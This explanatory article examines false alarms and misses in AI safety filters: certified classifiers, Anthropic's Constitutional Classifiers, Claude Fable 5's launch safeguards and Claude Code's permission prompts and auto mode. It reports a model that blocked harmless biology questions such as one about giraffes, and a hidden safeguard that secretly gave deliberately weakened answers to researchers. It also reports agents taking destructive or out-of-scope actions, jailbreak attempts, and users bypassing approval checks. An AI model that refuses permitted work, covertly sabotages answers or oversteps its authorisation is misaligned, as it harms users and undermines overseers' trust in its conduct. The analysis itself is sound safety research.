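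Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. With only two possible answers, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and the classifier calls 90% of the noisy copies harmless, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

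The proof bounds how quickly p_A can fall as an attacker moves the input. Moving the input a distance d shifts all its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and the attacker moves the input straight toward it, so p_A falls from Φ(z) to Φ(z − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. p_A stays above one half as long as d is less than σz, which is the simplified formula.

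Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance, which the user sets in advance, that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong.

Small samples also cause false alarms. Suppose the user wants 99.9% confidence, σ is 0.5, and all 100 noisy copies of a request get the same answer. The lower bound on p_A is then only 93.3%, which gives a certified radius of 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius is 1.6. A filter that requires a radius of 1 would refuse the request after 100 copies and pass it after 10,000.

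More samples can't remove every false alarm, however. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius is the largest anyone can guarantee from the two probabilities alone. The true distance to the nearest change of decision may be much greater, but finding it would require knowledge of the classifier itself, which the method deliberately doesn't use.

The noise also makes the classifier less accurate, and certifying a larger radius takes more noise. When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%.

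Smoothing also works on text, with a different kind of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of the text and certifies that the decision stays the same when up to a certain number of words are inserted, deleted or replaced.

Sampling took Zargarbashi and colleagues 2,000 runs of the classifier for each image, so they also tried a faster test that needs only one run beyond those that choose the answer. The guarantee for this test holds on average over future inputs, not for each input separately. It limits how often the test approves an input after an attacker has changed the decision, in this case to 5%. The faster test certified 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full smoothing, so it raised more false alarms.

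### When the protected set takes in harmless requests

The request "How do I rob a bank in Minecraft?" is about a video game, but a filter that protects against two added words has to refuse it, because removing the last two words leaves "How do I rob a bank?". The filter can't distinguish an innocent "in Minecraft" from one that an attacker added as a disguise.

The false alarm in this example can occur even if the classifier and the analysis are both perfect, because the protected set around the harmful question also contains a harmless one. Making the set smaller would let the Minecraft question through, but attackers could then get the harmful question past the filter by adding two words.

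This problem is much less serious with images. If every pixel changes by an amount too small to see, an image of a cat remains an image of a cat, so all images in the set should get the same answer. Kezins and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a comparable set for language, one that contains texts with similar meanings and that a computer can handle. Counting changed words is a poor substitute because one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and an attacker can rephrase a harmful request so completely that it falls far outside any set defined by that count.

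Kezins and colleagues tried to define the set by meaning instead. A classifier condenses the whole prompt into a long list of numbers before labeling it, and prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. They collected these lists for thousands of toxic prompts, drew a box around them, and checked whether the classifier's last step labels everything in the box as harmful. This step is a weighted sum followed by an increasing function, so a single calculation at the box's worst corner gives an exact answer, with no false alarms from loose bounds.

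The boxes separated toxic prompts from harmless ones poorly. For a classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model, a single box contained 83% of the toxic prompts that Kezins and colleagues had held back for testing. It also contained between 44 and 65 of the 100 harmless test prompts, depending on how one reads their definition of precision, and a filter that had to block the whole box would block those too. Dividing the box into several smaller ones reduced the harmless prompts inside to about a third, but the boxes then contained only about 61% of the toxic ones. For a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts.

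None of the three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tested passed. Every set of boxes contained at least one point that the classifier would label as harmless. Such a point might be a false alarm, because nobody can translate it back into text and there may be no prompt that produces it. But they also ran the toxic prompts through the classifiers, and some scored close to 0, so at least some of the failures were real.

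### When the classifier is wrong to begin with

A classifier can also misjudge a harmless request. No certificate corrects such errors, and a guarantee against missing harmful requests tends to make them more common. To miss fewer harmful requests, the operator lowers the *threshold*, the score at which the filter starts blocking, so the filter also blocks more harmless requests.

Kezins and colleagues tested each classifier on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts at two thresholds, one that balanced false alarms against missed toxic prompts and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts. They also modelled the toxic prompts as a cloud of points and calculated how much of the cloud each classifier would label correctly, which gives a probabilistic certificate. The prompt counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

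| Classifier | Threshold | Share of the toxic cloud certified | Toxic prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Balanced | 55% | 14 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT | No misses | 100% | 0 | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | Balanced | 90% | 15 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | No misses | 98% | 0 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same for both | 80% | 0 | 3 of 100 |

For BERT, a small language model from 2018, raising the certified share from 55% to 100% increased the false-block rate from 6% to 59%. At the 59% rate, if one request in 1,000 were harmful, 99.8% of blocked requests would be harmless. Llama-3.1-8B blocked far fewer harmless prompts because it was the better classifier, although its certified share was lower than BERT's at the strict threshold.

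The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less reassuring than they look. Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 200 prompts they used for testing. All three classifiers also scored some of the 10,000 toxic prompts used to build the cloud at 0.07 or less, below even the strict thresholds. An operator who wanted to catch those prompts would have to lower the threshold further and block more harmless ones. The certificates also cover only toxicity and only the last step of each classifier.

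### How much could better analysis recover?

Better analysis can remove only the false alarms that come from loose bounds. An exact analyzer would still block the Minecraft question and whatever the classifier wrongly labels harmful. The operator has to protect a different set to let the Minecraft question through, and somebody has to train a better classifier to fix the labeling errors.

Results for image classifiers give a rough idea of the proportions. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that a classifier gets right, and *certified accuracy* is the share it gets right with a certificate. The first three rows come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The last row is the smoothing result of Zargarbashi and colleagues, who don't report a clean accuracy with it.

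| Images | Protected set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Each pixel changes by up to 10% of the full range | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Each pixel changes by up to 30% of the full range | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | Each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
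| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | Distance of up to 0.14 | – | 56.08% |

The ImageNet distance allows a single pixel value to change by 36 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values to change by about one step each. The protected sets for photographs are therefore tiny, and nobody would notice the changes they allow.

Of every 100 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier got 65 right with a certificate, 14 right without one, and 21 wrong. A filter with this record would refuse 35 of every 100 harmless requests. Better analysis could let through at most 14 of those, and probably fewer, because for some images the decision actually changes within the protected set. The comparison is loose because choosing among ten kinds of object is a different task from recognising a harmful request.

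Loose bounds also indirectly cause some of the 21 errors. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but their bounds are too loose to certify many images. Researchers therefore train networks to have tight bounds, which makes them less accurate. CC-Dist, a competing training method, shows the same trade-off on a small scale, with a higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (81.55%) but a slightly lower certified accuracy (64.60%).

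Many of these training methods rely on plain interval bounds, and they may be close to their limit. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares several of them over the whole range of trade-offs and finds that they perform very similarly, probably because researchers have already tuned them as far as they will go. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves that for a data set of three points on a line, interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network fully robust, although fully robust networks do exist. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that for larger changes to CIFAR-10 images, up to 8 steps out of 255, the best results come from a different approach that limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

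The best-known certified result for requests to language models is better than those for photographs, but it covers a narrow kind of attack. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that its method, erase-and-check, certifiably detected 92% of harmful prompts with up to 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) added at the end, and passed 97% of harmless prompts.

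Astrée's developers had an easier task here because the C language already defined what counts as an error, so nearly all the false alarms they removed from the Airbus programs came from loose bounds. They came closest to the other problems with intended overflows in automotive code, where more precision didn't help either.

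## What happened when AI providers set their filters conservatively?

The filters on commercial language models are usually trained classifiers with no certificate. Such a filter refuses harmless requests because the classifier is mistaken, the threshold is strict or a rule is broad, never because a proof failed. These filters therefore can't show how many extra refusals certification would cause, but they do show how people react to excessive blocking and how far a provider can reduce it afterwards.

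Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published refusal rates for several generations of its filters. In June 2026 it released a model with safeguards it had deliberately made stricter than it considered ideal, and relaxed them over the summer.

### From 44% of traffic to an extra 0.38%

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter made of two classifiers. One reads the user's request, the other reads the model's answer as it is generated, and either can stop the exchange. Both are language models. Anthropic trained them on examples that another language model wrote from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of harmless and harmful topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is listed as harmless, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful.

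The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers prioritized resistance to attack, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that Sharma and colleagues themselves call impractically high. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 active participants found no single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

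An improved version for the same kinds of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. The developers had added many more harmless topics to the constitution, adjusted the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. In a separate test, training on the harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false alarms below fixed limits. A classifier that can't recognise harmless chemistry needs a more lenient threshold to stay within such a limit, so it misses more attacks.

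For one set of conversations, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Within limits like this, the developers looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks. Developers of a sound analyzer instead first require that it miss no errors of the kind it checks for, then try to reduce false alarms.

The well-known figure of 0.38% comes from another version, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than for the same model without the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the paper, also calls the figure an increase and adds that it was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues,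 2026), calls the same number a refusal rate, which a reader could easily mistake for the total.

The classifiers affected some users much more than others. On 1,000 chemistry-related queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the model refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That additional 3.4% is about nine times the increase for Claude.ai as a whole, where most people presumably don't ask about chemistry.

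### How a filter can flag a request without refusing it

The system that Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026 works in two stages. The first is a *probe*, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already produced while reading the request and writing its answer. This takes almost no extra computation, so the probe can check every exchange. If its score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, and refuses only if the result is too high.

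Cunningham and colleagues tried this on a month of traffic for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. If the probe had decided alone at the same threshold, it would have refused about one query in 18 instead of one in 2,000.

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage misses. Since a false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, designers have good reason to make that stage oversensitive. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own tests, and about 10% of ordinary traffic went on to the second stage. They report that OpenAI also uses two stages, and that the first stage of its biology filter only checks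 whether the content is about biology.

Engineers at Airbus had to examine Astrée's alarms themselves. A second program checks the AI filter's alarms instantly, but it has no soundness proof either, so it can wrongly dismiss a true alarm.

The new system's 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the older design's in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Anthropic's web post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but that figure compares 0.05% of queries with a 0.38-point increase in refused conversations, for two filters with different constitutions. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed much less computation and resisted attacks better.

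The web post also says that the 0.05% applies to harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all queries and doesn't report that anyone checked whether the flagged ones were harmless. Some may have been real attempts to get forbidden information, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on refusals of harmless queries. It also comes from a *shadow deployment*, usually a trial in which a system labels real traffic without acting on the labels, so it doesn't show how users would have reacted.

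### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Only vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's new classifiers covered whole fields, whereas the earlier ones had covered weapons. According to Anthropic's launch post, they looked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). They were meant to catch most biology and chemistry requests.

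In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggered a classifier went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a process called *fallback*, and the user saw a notice. Developers who used the more capable model through their own software got a refusal with a reason by default and had to set up fallback themselves, according to that model's revised system card, or safety document (Anthropic, 2026).

Fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user loses only the difference in ability between the two models. Someone who asks what a blood test means may not notice the difference, but a biologist who chose Fable 5 for its skill in biology loses the reason for using it.

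Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct detections as well as false alarms, and it is an average over all users, most of whom have little to do with the blocked fields.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated report with no named author, found that the blocking was uneven. It tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects.

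| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so falling back to it would have produced an answer every time. But the test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, where the blocks appeared as error messages. According to the report, one such error can stop a larger job in which several AI agents work together.

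The blocks add up to 43 of 120, or 36%. This total depends on which subjects the author chose, and the 11 virology blocks were expected. The samples are also small. A filter that blocked 80% of high-school biology questions would block 15 in a row about 4% of the time. But chance can't explain the difference between biology and mathematics.

Many of these blocks resulted from the classifier's instructions rather than from classification errors. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a classifier that stops a question about giraffes is working as instructed. As with the Minecraft question, a more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped as long as the instructions stayed the same.

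### The case for a wide margin and the case against it

Anthropic's first reason for its caution is that harmless and harmful biology can look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who want to cause harm can exploit this resemblance by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

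The company also argues that a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm, because a false alarm frustrates a user while a miss could contribute to a biological weapon. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help, and the company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

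Neither argument justifies blocking a question about giraffes. Anthropic defends that by arguing that a precise classifier takes a lot of work, and waiting for one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. A crude filter let programmers and lawyers use the model at once while biologists waited. This argument is reasonable if the provider narrows the filter soon afterwards, but much weaker if it doesn't.

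Some critics thought the filters blocked too much. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He complained that the model would refuse to help with cancer research, and argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and leaves humanity worse off. If he is right, the main harm of over-blocking is research that people don't do, which refusal rates don't measure. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, was much milder. He praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", and hoped the company could fix this over time.

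### The safeguard that users could not see

Another safeguard drew the fiercest protest. Anthropic did not want Fable 5 to help other companies, which might lack comparable safeguards, develop the most advanced language models faster. When a classifier detected such work, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer instead of falling back to another model, and the user was not told.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card's original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The methods included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal computations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

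AI researchers found the passage within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

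Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a company statement explaining the original choice. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives, which is partly why Anthropic hid the safeguard. After the reversal, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

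Willison welcomed the change in visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

How angry people get depends on more than how often a safeguard triggers. A user who sees a false alarm can rephrase the question, switch to another model or complain. If the safeguard is hidden, the user can do none of this, and any disappointing answer on the subject may be sabotage. Users also can't report false alarms they don't notice, so a button like Google's "Not useful" wouldn't have helped the provider find them. However, the people affected were AI researchers with large audiences, so the volume of protest is a poor measure of how many users were upset.

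### Fewer fallbacks in August and September

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the constitution to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, sought comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

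The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. For every 100 fallbacks before the change, about 15 remained, but Anthropic did not say what share of biology requests fell back before or after. The company says that it moved the boundary and that the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve either good or harmful purposes. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the narrower rule and how much from the more accurate classifier.

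Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% is probably the August figure repeated, not a further reduction, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 has.

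In cybersecurity, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but otherwise kept a wide safety margin because the model was more capable than its predecessor. According to the system card, the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Over-blocking may therefore be a recurring problem. If each more capable model gets a wider margin, Anthropic has to narrow its filters again each time.

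Anthropic lets vetted life scientists who need the blocked capabilities apply for access to models with more permissive safeguards. The public filter stays strict, and access to those capabilities depends on who the user is rather than on the individual request.

### Which of these figures are comparable?

| Filter | Rate | Share of what? | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic | All refusals |
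| Improved version for the same weapons | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic | Refusals that the developers describe as false positives |
| Version for chemical weapons | 0.38 points | Conversations | The increase over the model without classifiers |
| Two-stage system | 0.05% | Queries | All flags |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions | All triggers |
| Fable 5, hidden safeguard | About 0.03% | Traffic | All interventions, as an estimate |
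| Fable 5, outside test | 36% | Questions from eight chosen subjects | All blocks |

The table doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards triggered up to 100 times as often as the two-stage system, because a session can contain many requests and counts if even one triggers a fallback. Suppose every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions had a fallback. The rate per request would be 0.25% if each of those sessions had exactly one fallback, and 5% if every request in them triggered one. The actual rate is probably in between, because someone who asks one biology question is likely to ask another. Part of the difference is real, however, since Fable 5's safeguards covered far more subjects.

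Anthropic has also been inconsistent about what counts as a false positive. The September system card defines it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, the giraffe question was not a false positive at launch, because Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology then. But the company's August post calls such blocks false positives. In a similar disagreement, Google sided with the developers who received the reports.

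Complaints show which blocks bother people, but not how many people they bother. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include how many customers left or how much of their work they moved. It is plausible because these users can easily switch to another provider's model, unlike programmers who depend on the eBPF verifier.

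### Did more harmful requests get through afterwards?

Anthropic's researchers did measure misses for the earlier classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reran a random 10% of the queries from the attacks on the prototype against different versions of the system. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training alone, and 0.5% succeeded when the model also had both classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against the improved version, although it refused 1.74% of traffic compared with the prototype's 44%. The comparison favours the improved version somewhat, because the attackers had designed their queries for the prototype.

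Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each of their systems. They counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against their version of the older design, and one in 198,000 attempts against the final system. At the older design's rate, the expected number for the final system would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result suggests an improvement but doesn't prove it, and there is no sign that the lower refusal rate led to more misses.

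Together, the two studies suggest that Anthropic reduced both kinds of error for weapons-related questions, which a higher threshold alone could not have done.

The evidence on Fable 5 is thinner. At launch, an outside partner tested the cybersecurity safeguards with harmful single requests, and the model complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of attacks in a public bounty programme produced no universal method of getting past the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. After relaxing the biology classifier in August, Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gave no miss rate. The September system card covers further tests of the cybersecurity safeguards and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind. This result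 does not measure the share of ordinary harmful requests that get through.

Measuring the miss rate for the August change would require running the same harmful biology requests through the old and new classifiers. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they would need a collection of dangerous questions and experts to judge the answers. The outside test of false alarms needed only 120 questions from a public exam. Coverity's customers could also detect false alarms more easily than misses. Public pressure is therefore likely to push a provider towards fewer false alarms, whether or not misses are increasing.

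## Do users wave through or switch off AI safety prompts?

Users can't switch off the filters that a provider runs on its own servers, but they can switch off many of the safety checks in a *coding agent*. This is a program that uses a language model to do programming tasks on a person's computer. It edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages. In its original default mode, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stops before most of these actions and shows a *permission prompt* with the proposed command. It continues only after the user approves or rejects the command.

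Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative", because every file write and shell command triggers a prompt. A check that prompts the user before every action misses almost no unsafe ones, just as an analyzer that flags every line is trivially sound. Most of the prompts are unnecessary, since agents spend much of their time on routine steps such as running tests.

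The protection therefore depends on the person who answers the prompts. The Airbus engineers had time to trace each alarm to its cause, but a developer working with an agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of something else.

### How often users approve or bypass the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users approve the prompts without reading them. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

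Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will still approve 99.9% of them. Users can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. The 39% does show that users don't approve everything an agent proposes.

Many users avoid the prompts altogether:

| What users did | Share |
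|---|---|
| Wrote a standing permission for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Bypassed the checks, or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with the checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with standing permissions was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is also broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote a very broad one.

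Bypassing the prompts carries little risk when the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that automatically approving sandboxed commands reduces the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions in which users bypassed the prompts ran in a sandbox.

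New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

Even a careful reader can't always tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Of the 290 incident reports the paper examined, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

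### A classifier instead of prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In August the company made it the default for individual and team subscriptions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that later versions start in auto mode on every plan and warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

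Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later with version control. The classifier checks most other actions for anything the user hasn't authorised that is destructive, irreversible or likely to send data outside. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision.

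Like Anthropic's newer weapons filters, the classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and errs on the side of blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested them on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic employees | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones |
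|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but roughly tripled the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

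The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about 9 misses out of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The 52 actions were also all ones that an employee had rejected or somebody had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false blocks. It could reach 20 much sooner if a project repeatedly required a harmless action that the classifier misjudges. Usually, though, the agent retries once after a false block and the user doesn't have to do anything.

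Most of the blocks may still be false, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 83% of blocks are false. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and considers this evidence that the classifier is useful. But a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the Gusto figure alone doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

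Auto mode can also block an action that nobody has judged dangerous. In sessions where Anthropic's servers do the review, Claude Code denies an action if the server returns no verdict. A certified filter similarly refuses a request when its proof fails.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

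The testers rejected the command in 13.6% of cases, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the figures that Anthropic published:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Asking the testers about everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

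Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop paying attention to new ones. However, it is unclear from the published account whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

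Fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about 83% of the commands. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. They may also have cared less than usual, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake in a test environment would have no consequences for them, so developers working on their own projects might do considerably better.

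Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the results in the post that announced the new default. The post doesn't list the commands or give a false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier in this test. The 0.4% figure comes from other data and an earlier version of auto mode.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

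The classifier's performance depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses and false blocks than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use.

The evidence for auto mode concerns the average user. Anthropic accepts that the mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

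### What independent studies found

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped more than half of these seven.

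Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also only had to supervise, while the testers had coding work to finish.

None of the studies of bug finders varied the share of false alarms, but Yan's experiment did so as a side effect. In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. This reduced the share of needless prompts from 61% to 30%. The second group still stopped slightly fewer of the unwanted actions, which suggests that false alarms were not the main reason for misses. The evidence is limited, because the groups had only 34 and 44 members,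 and 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone. The second group may also have relied on the model to deal with anything serious.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved more of the unwanted actions than either other group.

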